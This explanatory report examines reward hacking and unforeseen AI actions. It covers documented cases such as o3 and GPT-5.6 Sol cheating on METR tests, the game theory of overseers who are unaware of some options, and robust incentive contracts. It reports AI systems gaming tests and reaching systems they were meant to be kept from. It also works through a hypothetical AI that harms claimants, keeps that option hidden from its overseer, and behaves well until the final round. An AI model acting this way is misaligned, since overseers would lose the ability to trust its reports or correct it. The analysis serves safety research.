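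Even the lowest figure depends on METR having recognised the cheating. If Sol used a trick that no reviewer spotted, the run would count as an honest success and raise the estimate. Marking a run as a failure could also make the estimate too low, if Sol could have done the task honestly.

### How many options were unimagined?

The table counts an option as known if anyone in the field knew of it.

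| Case | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert, blinking platforms | Unimagined | Developers of the game did not know of the bug |
| Thompson's circuit | Unimagined | It used coupling between parts with no connection |
| Box surfing | Unimagined | OpenAI did not know its environment allowed it |
| Elbow-walking robot | Believed unavailable | The team had considered walking without feet and thought it impossible |
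| o3 and METR's scoring code | Believed unavailable | METR had tested its tasks to prevent cheating |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests | Believed unavailable | METR had hidden the tests and answers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and the online answers | Believed unavailable | The answers were in code |
| Agents reaching real systems | Believed unavailable | The developers meant to confine the agents |
| Q\*bert, baiting the enemy | Neglected | The bug was already known |
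| Fixes left in a project's history | Neglected | The software's manual explains that old versions remain |
| Move 37 | Neglected | The move was legal and visible |

Only three of the eleven cases are clearly unimagined, and none of those involves a language model. All three date from 2019 or earlier and come from systems that could do only one narrow task. They support Yudkowsky's point that a system can surprise people without being more capable than they are. The Q\*bert bug and the circuit also fit the premise that people know only some of the rules. Box surfing fits it less well, because the researchers had chosen the rule that made it possible and, like the chess player, had failed to work out one of its consequences.

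In the language-model cases, the designers usually expected some kind of cheating but did not foresee the particular method. This is awareness of unawareness, and some testers have designed their procedures to account for it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has AI reviewers check transcripts against a list of known ways to cheat on each test. The list ends with an "other" category, and reviewers can also flag a solution as unintended.

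The table probably understates how often the people in charge were unaware of an option. By its standard, radon would count as neglected because surveyors know about it, even if the homeowner does not. Similarly, a test designer may not know that old versions stay in a project's files, even if the manual covers it.

People report these cases because they are striking, so the count of three out of eleven is not a rate. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes and chose 32 from 90 submissions. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. METR gives rates for o3, which reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and, on one task from another set, did so at some point in every run. But these are rates of cheating, and METR did not record which methods its designers had thought of beforehand. The hide-and-seek study comes closest to giving a rate of unforeseen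 options, since the researchers say four of its six stages did not surprise them, but they said so afterwards.

Options that nobody imagined may also be the most likely to escape notice. People investigated the cases above because a score was absurd, a robot's feet were in the air or a circuit failed when it should have worked. An unforeseen plan that produces an ordinary-looking success gives nobody a reason to investigate. METR compared its two methods of finding cheats, an AI reviewer and a check for high scores, on runs by an older Claude model. The reviewer found four cases, and the check found three, two of which the reviewer had also found. If the methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the total is 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6, which is one more than the five cases they found between them. The numbers are tiny, and the estimate may be too low because a cheat that is hard for one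 method to spot is probably hard for the other.

Hindsight biases the sorting in the opposite direction, because an option such as box surfing seems obvious once somebody has explained it. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this when they judge the original researchers. None of the eleven cases shows that people could not have foreseen the option, because nobody reports having searched hard for it beforehand. METR's tests of its own tasks come closest, but METR does not say how thorough they were. Q\*bert players missed the bug for decades, but most of them were not looking for bugs.

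### Does it grow with capability?

Hide-and-seek gives the clearest evidence that more search finds more unforeseen options. The seekers' design and reward stayed the same, and they discovered box surfing only after hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues also varied how much experience the agents learned from at each step of training. With the two smallest amounts, the agents never progressed to locking the ramps. When the arenas varied less from game to game, fewer strategies emerged, which fits the view that richer domains contain more unforeseen options. But this is one experiment on one simple game, and it varied the amount of training rather than general capability.

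The evidence on how often language models cheat is mixed. METR had the impression that o3 reward hacked substantially more than earlier models, and Sol later had the highest rate METR had detected with its setup. Rogero compares three other studies, in which Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, showed the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, a set of long coding tasks, more capable models generally cheated less. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of leading systems, and several of them also learned to reward hack.

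Part of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the tasks. The models in *Countdown-Code* started to cheat when their honest performance stopped improving or fell. Gui's models rarely tried to cheat on easy tasks, and none did when asked to add a missing label to an image format. A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat on a fixed set of tasks, but its developers will also give it harder ones. *Countdown-Code*, however, found less cheating on harder problems, apparently because the cheats were harder to carry out. Gui counted attempts to cheat, including hopeless ones, so the two results are compatible.

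Rogero finds a clearer trend in how sophisticated the cheating is, from simulated bodies that exploit a flaw in the physics to models that work out which test they are taking. However, Rogero draws this trend from a list of notable incidents, and newer models have more freedom to act. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, points out that letting an agent write and run code gives it many new, unintended ways to solve a task. A less capable model with the same tools might have found some of those solutions.

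Gui also doubts that the behaviour he saw shows intelligence. He thinks the models learned it as a shortcut during training, in environments where they could access the answer. His experiment does not test this directly, but the models used similar sequences of commands, which is consistent with his explanation. If he is right, much of today's reward hacking is models repeating a trick that once worked, and its frequency is better evidence of how carefully developers built the training environments than of how far the models can search.

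Cheating rates cannot show whether more capable systems find more options that people have not thought of, because a model can cheat constantly using one well-known method. To test this directly, designers could first list every way they can think of to get a high score, then count how many of the methods used by successive models are not on the list.

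## What does game theory predict when the overseer sees a smaller game than the AI?

A test designer who overlooks a route to a high score sees a smaller game than the model she is testing. Game theorists describe a game by its players, the moves open to each, and the payoff each receives for every possible outcome. They usually assume that all the players know these things. In the 2000s, several dropped this assumption to study players who do not know every move.

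Suppose an overseer at an insurance company has a backlog of claims. She can work through it herself or delegate it to an AI system. The AI can assess each claim honestly, or it can take a shortcut she knows about, approving every claim. It can also take an action X that she has never conceived of, such as sending claimants messages that frighten them into withdrawing. The AI's payoff is the result's score on the AI's own objective.

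| What happens | Overseer's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the task | 2 | 0 |
| She delegates, and the AI works honestly | 6 | 3 |
| She delegates, and the AI takes the shortcut | 1 | 1 |
| She delegates, and the AI takes X | −10 | 5 |

Her subjective game, the game as she conceives it, lacks the last row. In that game the AI prefers 3 to 1, so she expects it to work honestly, which would give her 6, and she delegates. The AI then takes X and she gets −10. She reasoned correctly about the moves she knew, and thinking harder about them would only have made her more confident.

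Game theorists usually predict play with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In every Nash equilibrium of the full table, the overseer keeps the task because the AI would respond to delegation with X. This prediction is wrong because the overseer is unaware of X and so cannot keep the task in order to avoid it.

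*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) makes the same point with a game in which unawareness has the opposite effect. Player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to player B. B then chooses between two endings, one worth 2 to A and 3 to B, the other worth 0 to A and 2 to B. If A knows about both endings, she passes, since B will choose the one better for both. If she is unaware of the better ending, she stops. Unawareness makes A too cautious and the claims overseer too trusting, so the direction of the error depends on what the player has missed.

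### From one game to several

The solution is to replace the single game with a family of games. Halpern and Rêgo record which game a player believes she is in at each point where she moves. Feinberg (2020), in *Games with Unawareness*, instead lists views: the game as Alice sees it, the game as Alice thinks Bob sees it, and so on. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, start from a tree of everything that can physically happen and cut off branches to make smaller trees. A player at a point in the large tree may have only a smaller tree in mind. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, speak of a forest of game trees and observe that the different formalisms share the same basic concept of unawareness.

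Feinberg requires that anything Alice thinks Bob is considering must also be part of Alice's own game. So the claims overseer cannot protect herself by assuming the AI is cleverer than she is. She can assume it will choose perfectly among the moves she knows, but the AI she imagines is as unaware of X as she is.

Halpern and Rêgo then generalise the Nash equilibrium. They give a strategy to each pair (i, G), where i is a player and G is a game that i believes to be the true one at some point. The strategies form a generalised Nash equilibrium if each is a best response within its own game. The claims example has three such pairs:

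- The overseer, in her subjective game, delegates.
- The AI as she imagines it, in her subjective game, works honestly.
- The real AI, in the true game, takes X.

She has no strategy for the true game because she never believes that she is in it. All three strategies are best responses, so this is an equilibrium, and she gets −10. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player wishes they had chosen differently once they learn the others' strategies, but in a generalised one, a player can get a result that she did not think possible.

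Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has at least one generalised equilibrium. They combine all the subjective games into one large standard game, in which each pair of a player and a subjective game counts as a separate player. Chance first picks one of the subjective games, and each pair earns a payoff only if chance picks its game. An equilibrium of the large game translates back into a generalised equilibrium of the original. The overseer may still do badly in that equilibrium.

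There can also be more than one equilibrium. In the claims example, the overseer might keep the task because she expects the AI to take the shortcut. The AI she imagines loses nothing by planning this, since it never gets to move. The plan isn't credible, because that imagined AI would prefer honest work if she did delegate. Halpern and Rêgo find a similar equilibrium in their own example and suggest stricter definitions that would exclude it.

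Heifetz and colleagues doubt that equilibrium is the right concept. An equilibrium makes most sense as the result of a period of learning or a prior agreement between the players, and a player who has just discovered a new move has neither. They use rationalizability instead, which covers the choices a player could make while believing, as far as the evidence allows, that the others are rational. An overseer who reasons this way dismisses the shortcut and delegates, and the AI takes X. Rationalizability therefore gives only one prediction, whereas generalised equilibrium gave two.

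The doubt also limits what the example can show, because an overseer who sees X happen will know from then on that X is possible. But according to *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), even when players discover features of a game by playing it, some may never become fully aware of it. If the frightened claimants never complain, the claims overseer will see only that the backlog shrank quickly and will delegate again.

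### Wrong beliefs about what the other side knows

A player can know every move and still do badly because she is wrong about what the other player knows. In one of Feinberg's examples, Alice has an action that she believes is secret. Bob knows about it and knows that she thinks he does not. If they both understood the situation fully, the only Nash equilibrium would give each a payoff of 2. Instead, Alice expects Bob to play as if the secret action did not exist and plans to use it to get 4. Bob foresees this and protects himself, so she gets 0 and he gets 1. An overseer who relies on a hidden test takes a similar risk, since the AI may have worked out that the test exists.

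In another of his examples, good behaviour does not last. Alice and Bob play ten rounds of a game in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. Each knows about defection but believes that the other has never thought of it and would learn of it by seeing it. Each therefore cooperates for nine rounds and plans to defect in the last, expecting 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. Because both defect in the tenth round, each ends up with 18.

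The claims example works the same way if the overseer has ten backlogs and would stop delegating after seeing X. An AI that takes X at once gets only 5, while one that works honestly nine times and then takes X gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Nine good results are therefore poor evidence that a far-sighted AI lacks a harmful option. Delegating still leaves the overseer better off, with 9 × 6 − 10 = 44 compared with 20 for doing all the work herself. If X gave her −1,000 instead of −10, she would end with −946.

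### Why the AI does not mention X

Suppose the AI could tell the overseer about X before she decides, and she could then forbid it without any loss. She would forbid X and delegate, and the AI would get 3 for honest work. If the AI says nothing, it gets 5. Its silence raises its payoff by 2 and lowers hers by 16, from 6 to −10. If she couldn't forbid X, she would keep the task after learning about it and the AI would get 0, so the AI does better by staying silent in both cases.

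People in ordinary business have the same incentive. Feinberg describes a baker who is due to deliver to a coffee shop on Monday. The shop's owner sees unexpected road works that give the delivery a 50% chance of failing, and he knows the baker is unaware of them. If he calls her, she can invoke a clause on unforeseen events, deliver on Tuesday and still charge the full price, which gives her a payoff of 3 and him −2. If he doesn't call, each gets 0 on average. He therefore keeps quiet, although calling would have raised their combined payoff. In an extended version, the baker learns of the road works anyway, because an employee the owner hadn't thought of lives near them and texts her.

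A person who is unaware of an option can infer nothing from someone else's silence about it. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate this with a couple who want to go to a concert together. She prefers Bach and he prefers Stravinsky, but his favorite would be a Mozart concert in a distant town, which he can reach only in her car. Her payoff would be 2 if they went to the Mozart and 3 if they went to the Bach. If she refuses to lend him the car, he can infer that she gave up 2 because she hopes for 3, so he goes to the Bach. Now suppose the Mozart concert is in their own town, but he has never heard of it and she does not mention it. He then has no refusal to interpret and cannot tell which concert she will choose.

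The example also shows that being unaware of an action differs from being unable to take it. Here the prediction is more definite when the concert is unavailable than when a player is unaware of it, but *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023) notes that neither case always gives the more definite prediction.

The AI both takes X and hides it because X gives it a higher payoff than honest work. An AI successfully trained to care about the overseer's approval would have different payoffs and might do neither.

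Even then, the AI could misunderstand her by assuming that she already knows about X. Her decision to delegate would then look like consent, because someone who knew about X and objected to it would have forbidden it or kept the task. Rationalizability makes this mistake more likely, since it requires a player to look for a sensible reason behind what the other has done.

### A move called "something I have not thought of"

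So far the overseer has not suspected that anything is missing from her game. If she does suspect it, which is called awareness of unawareness, Halpern and Rêgo add a virtual move to her subjective game. The virtual move is a placeholder for an action she cannot describe, and she guesses its payoffs.

Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the AI has such a move. She guesses that it would give her −10 and the AI 5, so she expects the AI to take the move whenever it is available. Delegating is then worth

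(1 − p) × 6 + p × (−10) = 6 − 16p.

She gets 2 by keeping the task, so delegating is at least as good for her if 6 − 16p is at least 2, or p is at most 0.25. If the virtual move would give her −L instead of −10, p can be at most 4 ÷ (6 + L).

| Guessed harm | Highest p at which delegation pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004% |

When the harm is large, p times the harm must stay below about 4, her gain from delegating if nothing goes wrong.

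The decision now depends on p and the size of the harm, and the theory provides neither. Halpern and Rêgo prove that a generalised equilibrium still exists when players use virtual moves, but this holds whatever payoffs the players guess. The placeholder may not correspond to any real move, and the consequences she imagines may be unrelated to what would actually happen. She must also guess the AI's payoff from X. If she thinks it is less than 3, she expects the AI not to use X and delegates regardless of p.

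She should allow for pleasant surprises too, like the ending that A overlooked, though this requires another guess. If there is also a 50% chance that the AI will find an unforeseen plan worth 12 to her, delegation is worth 9 − 16p and is worthwhile as long as p is no more than about 44%.

Halpern and Rêgo compare virtual moves to the way a chess program searches to a certain depth and then estimates the value of the position. An overseer has less to base such an estimate on. Programmers can check a chess program's estimates against millions of finished games, but nobody has a comparable record of actions that overseers failed to conceive of. The closest data are on cheating, such as the 0.7% of runs in which o3 reward hacked on METR's large set of tasks. These data don't measure how often an AI takes unforeseen actions or how much harm one would do. Even if p were 0.7%, the decision would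 depend on the harm, since delegating would be sensible at a harm of 10 and a mistake at a harm of 1,000.

She could try to learn p by delegating repeatedly and watching for incidents. If the runs are independent and p stays the same, 11 runs without an incident would make her 95% confident that p is below 25%. To be equally confident that p is below 0.4%, she would need about 750 runs without an incident. A single incident at that level of harm would cancel the gains from 250 successes. A far-sighted AI that waits for the last round would also break the assumption that the runs are independent.

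She can still use her suspicion to work out how much it is worth to search for the missing action before deciding whether to delegate. If a perfect search would let her find X and forbid it, she could always delegate safely and get 6. Without the search she gets 6 − 16p or 2, whichever is higher, so the search is worth 1.6 when p is 10% and 4 when p is 25% or more. Heifetz and colleagues give a milder example, in which a doctoral student decides to read a book because he suspects it contains a better thesis topic, though he doesn't know what that topic is.

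### Reach as a different set of problems

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) use ordinary decision theory, rather than games with unawareness, to analyze when a person should delegate to an AI whose values may differ from hers. Their answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its "reach", meaning the acts available to it.

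The conditions for trusting an agent with every possible problem are very demanding. Herrmann and colleagues cite a theorem that a person who shares the agent's values should delegate every problem to it only if she totally trusts its beliefs. That means whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some number, she must come to expect at least that number too. The condition is stricter if their values may differ. For any two acts, if she would prefer one after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too.

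Trusting the AI with some problems is much easier. Suppose a woman who gives rain a 50% chance will face a bet on it, at odds she does not yet know. Her adviser will say either 60% or 40%. She knows that it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%, so his estimates are too timid. Whatever the odds turn out to be, she should let him decide, since he will never do worse than she would on her own and will sometimes do better. She would still disagree with some of his choices. If he says 60%, he will turn down a bet that wins 10 cents if it rains and loses 90 cents if it does not, although she would know from his estimate that it was certain to win.

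The claims overseer can apply the same distinction to her list. She and the AI both prefer honest work to the shortcut, so she can safely trust it to choose between those two. But the AI also has a third option, X, which she did not examine, and they disagree about it because X is the worst outcome for her and the best for the AI. Limited trust is therefore safe only if she knows which options the AI can choose from.

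Herrmann and colleagues allow that an AI may have options people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may meet situations people would not. They represent this by giving the person two probability distributions, one over the problems she would face herself and one over those the AI would face. They score each party by its expected losses from wrong decisions minus its expected gains from right ones, so a lower score is better.

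In one example, Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes with uncertain contents, and Bob can reach the same three plus two more that contain only gains. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, so their scores differ only because Bob can reach more boxes. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57, and lower is better, so Alice should delegate to Bob.

Herrmann and colleagues add that reach can also make things much worse. Suppose that Bob can reach a sixth box, which always costs Alice 10, and that somebody pays him to open it. His score, calculated the same way, rises to about 0.36, so Alice should keep the decision. But if she has never thought of the sixth box, she calculates with only five, gets −1.57 and delegates.

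### What is lost by turning unawareness into uncertainty

Alice can include the sixth box without describing it. She can assign some probability to "a box that would lose me 10 and that Bob would open", which is the same as a virtual move. Both methods turn unawareness into uncertainty and produce the same arithmetic as a case with no unawareness. If the claims overseer knew about X and assigned probability p to the AI having discovered it, delegation would again be worth 6 − 16p.

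For deciding whether to delegate, this may be good enough, but a placeholder does not tell her what to forbid.

The conversion also hides how she would react to a surprise. Heifetz and colleagues describe a decision-maker who must choose between two policies on the advice of an expert who shares her interests. The expert can send only a 0 or a 1, and lying would leave him much worse off. She is unaware of the circumstances in which policy 1 would be better. When he sends a 1, she concludes that he has behaved irrationally and sticks with policy 0. If she had conceived of those circumstances but thought them impossible, the message would have persuaded her that they had arisen, and she would have switched. Likewise, if an honest AI warned the claims overseer without explaining X, she might think it was malfunctioning.

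The overseer also cannot plan what she will do after the surprise because, as Foo and Schipper explain, a player cannot choose in advance among strategies she cannot yet conceive of. When she becomes aware of a new move, she has a new game to analyse, and Halpern and Rêgo do not require her strategy in that game to have anything in common with her old one. If she could assign a probability to every possible problem, she could work out beforehand how she would respond to each.

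How much an outside analyst loses is less clear. Halpern and Rêgo prove that every generalised equilibrium corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of a standard game, so one could argue that the new theory adds nothing. Feinberg can translate games with unawareness into standard games of incomplete information when players move once and simultaneously, but the usual equilibrium of the translated game allows more outcomes than his own does. He says the analyst would essentially have to rebuild the game with unawareness to recover the narrower prediction. The results are compatible because Halpern and Rêgo's standard game already treats each of a person's views of the situation as a separate player. The analyst has to know about X to construct that game, so the overseer could not use it to find out what she has missed.

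## Can rewards be designed to work for actions nobody listed?

A firm promises a salesman a bonus of 8 for any sale. The only way it knows he can earn the bonus is by preparing a proper pitch. That takes effort, which he counts as a loss of 4, and half the time it leads to a sale worth 200. His expected bonus is 4, which just makes up for the effort, and the firm expects to make 100 − 4 = 96. But the salesman has a brother who will buy something worth 1 whenever he asks. Selling to his brother takes no effort and earns him the full 8, so he does that instead, and the firm ends up with 1 − 8 = −7.

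No reward could have worked better than the bonus for the action the firm knew about, because the salesman won't make the pitch for less than 4 on average. The bonus failed because it depended on whether there was a sale, not on how much the sale was worth. Those two measures were equivalent for the pitch but not for the action involving the brother.

The example assumes that the salesman makes the pitch even though he gains nothing by it, because economists usually suppose that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, calls this the "benevolence hypothesis" and notes that a tiny extra bonus makes it unnecessary, though such a bonus would not help with the brother.

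An overseer who suspects that her model of the game is missing a move can add a virtual move to stand for it, but she then has to guess how likely the move is and how much harm it would do. Economists have since found a way to set rewards without making either guess, although it requires other things that may be just as hard to get.

### A share of the output

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows some of the actions available to an agent and thinks any others may be available too. She assigns no probabilities to these other actions and judges each contract by its worst-case guarantee, the lowest expected payoff it gives her across every set of actions that includes the ones she knows. Carroll proves that she gets the best guarantee from a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of whatever he produces, as a sales commission does.

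The model describes an action only by its cost to the agent and the probability of each level of output. Selling to the brother is "cost 0, output 1 for certain". This lets the principal consider every possible action without being able to name any of them. She knows there may be actions she hasn't thought of, which is called awareness of unawareness, but she has to conceive of every possible level of output.

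Suppose that she pays a share a of output, and that the known action has expected output E and cost c. The agent can get aE − c from it, so he will choose an unlisted action only if it gives him at least as much. If that action has expected output E′ and cost c′, then

aE′ − c′ ≥ aE − c.

His cost cannot be negative, so aE′ must be at least aE − c. Dividing by a gives

E′ ≥ E − c/a.

The principal keeps a share 1 − a of the output, so she expects at least

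(1 − a)(E − c/a).

For the salesman's pitch, E is 100 and c is 4. If the firm pays him 20%, the pitch gives him 20 − 4 = 16. Selling to his brother would now earn him only 0.2, so he ignores it. Any unlisted action he would choose over the pitch must pay him at least 16, so it must produce at least 16 ÷ 0.2 = 80. The firm keeps 80% of what he produces, so it would get at least 64.

A larger share makes the agent care more about output but leaves the principal with less of it. The bound multiplies out to E + c − (aE + c/a), so it is highest when the part in brackets is smallest. This happens at a = √(c/E), which here is √0.04 = 0.2. The guarantee is then (√E − √c)² = (10 − 2)² = 64.

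| Salesman's share | Least output from an unlisted action he prefers | Firm's guarantee | Firm's payoff if he makes the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 90 |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| 50% | 92 | 46 | 50 |
| 90% | 95.6 | 9.6 | 10 |

A share can also be badly chosen. At 4%, the salesman's share again only just covers his effort, so he will abandon the pitch for almost any action that takes no effort, and the guarantee is zero.

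The table also shows that the guarantee costs the firm 16 if the salesman has no unlisted actions, since the firm makes 80 with a 20% share and 96 with the bonus. If the only thing it may have overlooked is the brother, who exists with probability q, the bonus is worth 96 − 103q on average, so the share is better once q is more than about 16%. A principal who judges contracts by their worst case ignores q, so she will pay for protection even against very unlikely tricks. Carroll doubts that real contract writers calculate worst cases. He thinks they may settle for a rule that does reasonably well across a range of rough models.

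Carroll shows that, in his model, the guarantee is the same whether the agent has one unlisted action or any number of them. The agent will choose only one, and it must still pay him at least 16.

### Why no other contract guarantees more

Carroll's proof shows that for any other contract, some share does at least as well. Suppose the firm pays a bonus of 40 for any sale worth 100 or more. The pitch then gives the salesman 20 − 4 = 16, just as the 20% share did. But the bonus is no larger for a sale of 200 than for a sale of 100, so he has no reason to aim above 100. He would prefer a free action with slightly more than a 40% chance of a sale of 100, because it would pay him slightly more than 16. The firm would then get about 40 in output, pay him about 16 and keep about 24.

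A straight line from zero through the point where the bonus pays the most per unit of output, 40 for an output of 100, gives the salesman a 40% share. The share pays at least as much as the bonus at every level of output, and his gain from the pitch rises to 40 − 4 = 36, up from 16. Under the bonus, the firm was sure to keep at least 60 for every 40 it paid him, which guaranteed it 16 × 60/40 = 24. Under the share, it keeps exactly 60 for every 40, and the guarantee rises to 36 × 60/40 = 54. Lowering the share to 20% raises the guarantee to 64.

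In some contracts the line does not start at zero, so the agent receives a fixed payment as well as a share. The principal can drop the fixed payment without changing what the agent does, because the agent would receive it whatever he did.

A contract that does not pay a fixed share can sometimes tie with the best one. If no sale can be worth more than 200, a bonus of 40 for a sale of exactly 200 also guarantees 64. They tie because the pitch produces only 0 or 200. Carroll shows that if every known action, apart from doing nothing, can produce every level of output, only fixed-share (linear) contracts are optimal.

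A principal who knows every action can often do better than any fixed share. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example in which one action costs the agent nothing and produces 1, and the other costs 4/3 and produces 3. If the principal pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing for an output of 1, she keeps 5/3, whereas a fixed share leaves her with at most 1. With n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best fixed share.

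The same paper questions Carroll's assumption that the principal knows some actions perfectly and others not at all. In its model, the principal knows the cost and average output of every action but not how the output varies. A fixed share again gives her the best worst-case guarantee. But all the actions are on her list, so the result doesn't protect her against the brother.

### What the guarantee needs

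The guarantee depends on output being all that the principal cares about. Suppose the salesman can make a sale worth 100 by lying about the product. Lying takes no effort, but it does 1,000 of harm that doesn't appear in the sales figures. With a 20% share he gets 20 from lying and 16 from the pitch, so he lies. The firm's accounts show a gain of 80, above the promised 64, but the true result is 80 − 1,000 = −920. Changing his share would not help, because the pitch also brings in 100 on average but costs him 4 in effort.

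If the firm can measure the harm, it can subtract that harm from the agent's output. Lying then produces −900 and earns him nothing. But output can now fall far below zero while his pay cannot, so he has a reason to gamble, because he shares the gains but not the losses. Suppose he finds a free gamble with a 41% chance of producing 200 and a 59% chance of losing 1,000. On average, it pays him 16.4, slightly more than the pitch does, and costs the firm about 524.

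Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero for convenience. If the true minimum is lower, the principal can pay a share of the amount by which output exceeds it. The theorem still holds, but the guarantee may no longer be worth having. With a minimum of −1,000, the best share for motivating the pitch is about 6% of the amount by which output exceeds −1,000. The salesman would then receive about 60 for producing nothing, and the firm's guarantee would be about −29, so it would do better not to hire him.

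The agent must also gain only through the payment. The derivation relied on this when it assumed that an action's cost cannot be negative. A negative cost is a private benefit, such as a discount the salesman gets from a supplier for pushing its products. If an unlisted action could give him a private benefit of up to B, the least output the firm can count on falls to E − (c + B)/a. With a 20% share, a benefit of 16 reduces this to zero. The firm can recover part of the loss by raising his share to about 45%, which guarantees it about 31. But if the benefit could be 96 or more, the full value of the pitch minus its cost, no contract guarantees the firm anything. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable where the agent might be able to steal all the output.

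The last assumption, that payments cannot be negative, makes the principal's problem harder. Without it, the firm could charge the salesman 96 in advance and let him keep everything he sold, an arrangement economists call "selling the firm to the agent". The firm would be certain of its 96, and the salesman would still be willing to make the pitch and would keep the gain from any better action he knew of. A fixed share is the best substitute when the agent cannot pay in advance.

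Other assumptions matter less. In Carroll's model, a fixed share is still optimal when the principal knows that large outputs require effort. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* extends the approach to experts hired to gather information. The principal pays the expert according to how well a decision based on the expert's report turns out, and the best contract is a variant of a fixed share.

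### Drawing the share at random

The firm can raise its guarantee by choosing the share at random. Kambhampati (2022) proves in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that whenever the best fixed share is above zero, choosing between that share and a slightly lower one with equal probability guarantees the firm more than either share alone.

Suppose the firm tosses a coin to decide between 20% and 15%. If it always paid 20%, its worst case would be a free action producing just over 80. If it always paid 15%, the guarantee would be about 62, because then even a free action producing just over 73 could tempt the salesman. But he has the same actions available whichever way the coin lands. If he has the action that produces 80, he will also use it at 15%, since it is free and produces more than 73. The firm gets the output that goes with the higher share and half the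 time pays only the lower one. Its guarantee is

½ × 0.80 × 80 + ½ × 0.85 × 80 = 66.

Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, found the best random contract. The principal first chooses the maximum share m that makes (mE − c) ÷ [−ln(1 − m)] as large as possible, where E and c again describe the single known action. She then draws the actual share at random from between 0 and m, and the probability that it is at most a is ln(1 − a) ÷ ln(1 − m). For the salesman, m is about 27% and the guarantee is about 73, compared with 64 for the best fixed share. Half the time he would be offered less than about 15%.

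The gain from randomising is larger when the known action is barely worth its cost. If the pitch cost 90 instead of 4, the best fixed share would guarantee only about 0.26, and the best random share about 2. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ratio of the random guarantee to the fixed one has no upper limit. It also shows that the principal only needs to offer a share of output, whatever she draws, so randomising changes the size of the share but Carroll's main idea still holds.

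Randomising would be useless if the agent's unlisted actions could change after the draw, because the worst case could then be different for each share. Kambhampati and colleagues think randomising should help when the uncertainty is about what is physically possible, because the draw does not alter that. It may help less with an AI system that developers train after drawing the reward, since the reward then influences which actions the system discovers.

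### Learning from what agents do

A principal who hires repeatedly can also learn from the actions that agents choose. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, studies one who hires a series of agents, sees what each of them does and what it costs him, and then sets the next contract. How much she learns depends on how the agents' options are related:

- If each agent's options are unrelated to the others', she learns nothing useful and offers the same share every time.
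- If later agents have all the options of earlier ones and possibly more, an action she has seen once goes on her list for good.
- If all the agents have the same options, she also learns from what they did not do.

Suppose a salesman on a 20% share makes the pitch. If the next salesman has exactly the same options, the firm now knows that none of them is better for him than the pitch at 20%. If it offers 20% again and he breaks ties in its favour, it is guaranteed 80 instead of 64. But if the next salesman may have new options, the guarantee is still 64, because one of them could be a free action that produces just over 80.

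Liu finds that starting with a fixed share is optimal in all three cases, but the best share varies. In a version with two periods and one known action, the firm should start with a higher share than usual if options can grow, because generous pay makes it harder for valuable actions to stay hidden. If the options stay the same, it should start with a lower share, because it can profitably reuse the first contract in the second period, and reuse is worth more when the firm keeps more of the output.

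A principal who sees only the output can learn by trial and error too, and this is much easier if she uses only fixed shares. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) covers a principal who adjusts her contract over many rounds. With fixed shares, her average loss per round, compared with the best share in hindsight, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/S^(1/3) over S rounds. After a million rounds, that factor is 1/100. If she considers every contract on ten possible outcomes, the loss cannot shrink faster than 1/S^(1/12), which is still about 1/3 after a million rounds. Fixed shares are easier to learn because a share slightly above the best one costs her only slightly more, whereas a small change in a complicated contract can suddenly make the agent switch to a bad action.

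These results could apply to AI systems, because copies of one model have much the same options, and a newer model probably has most of the older one's options and some new ones. But each agent in Liu's model cares only about his own contract. An AI system that expects to be used again could hold back its best unlisted action, as the system in the claims example does when it works honestly until the last backlog. Liu's principal must also see which action the agent took, but METR could not be sure it had caught every cheat even after reading transcripts closely.

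Asking the agent what he can do is less useful than watching him. A principal might offer a menu of contracts, hoping that agents with different options would choose different contracts and so reveal what they can do. Carroll proves that no menu improves on the guarantee of the best single contract, and Kambhampati and colleagues prove the same for random contracts.

### What AI objectives leave out

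Economists have a separate theory of incomplete contracts, associated above all with Oliver Hart. An incomplete contract does not specify what the parties should do in every situation, because the parties cannot foresee every situation, because writing them all down would cost too much, or because the parties could not prove to a court which one had arisen. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They treat the reward that developers give a system as an incomplete contract, and the developers' actual intentions as the contract they would have written if they could.

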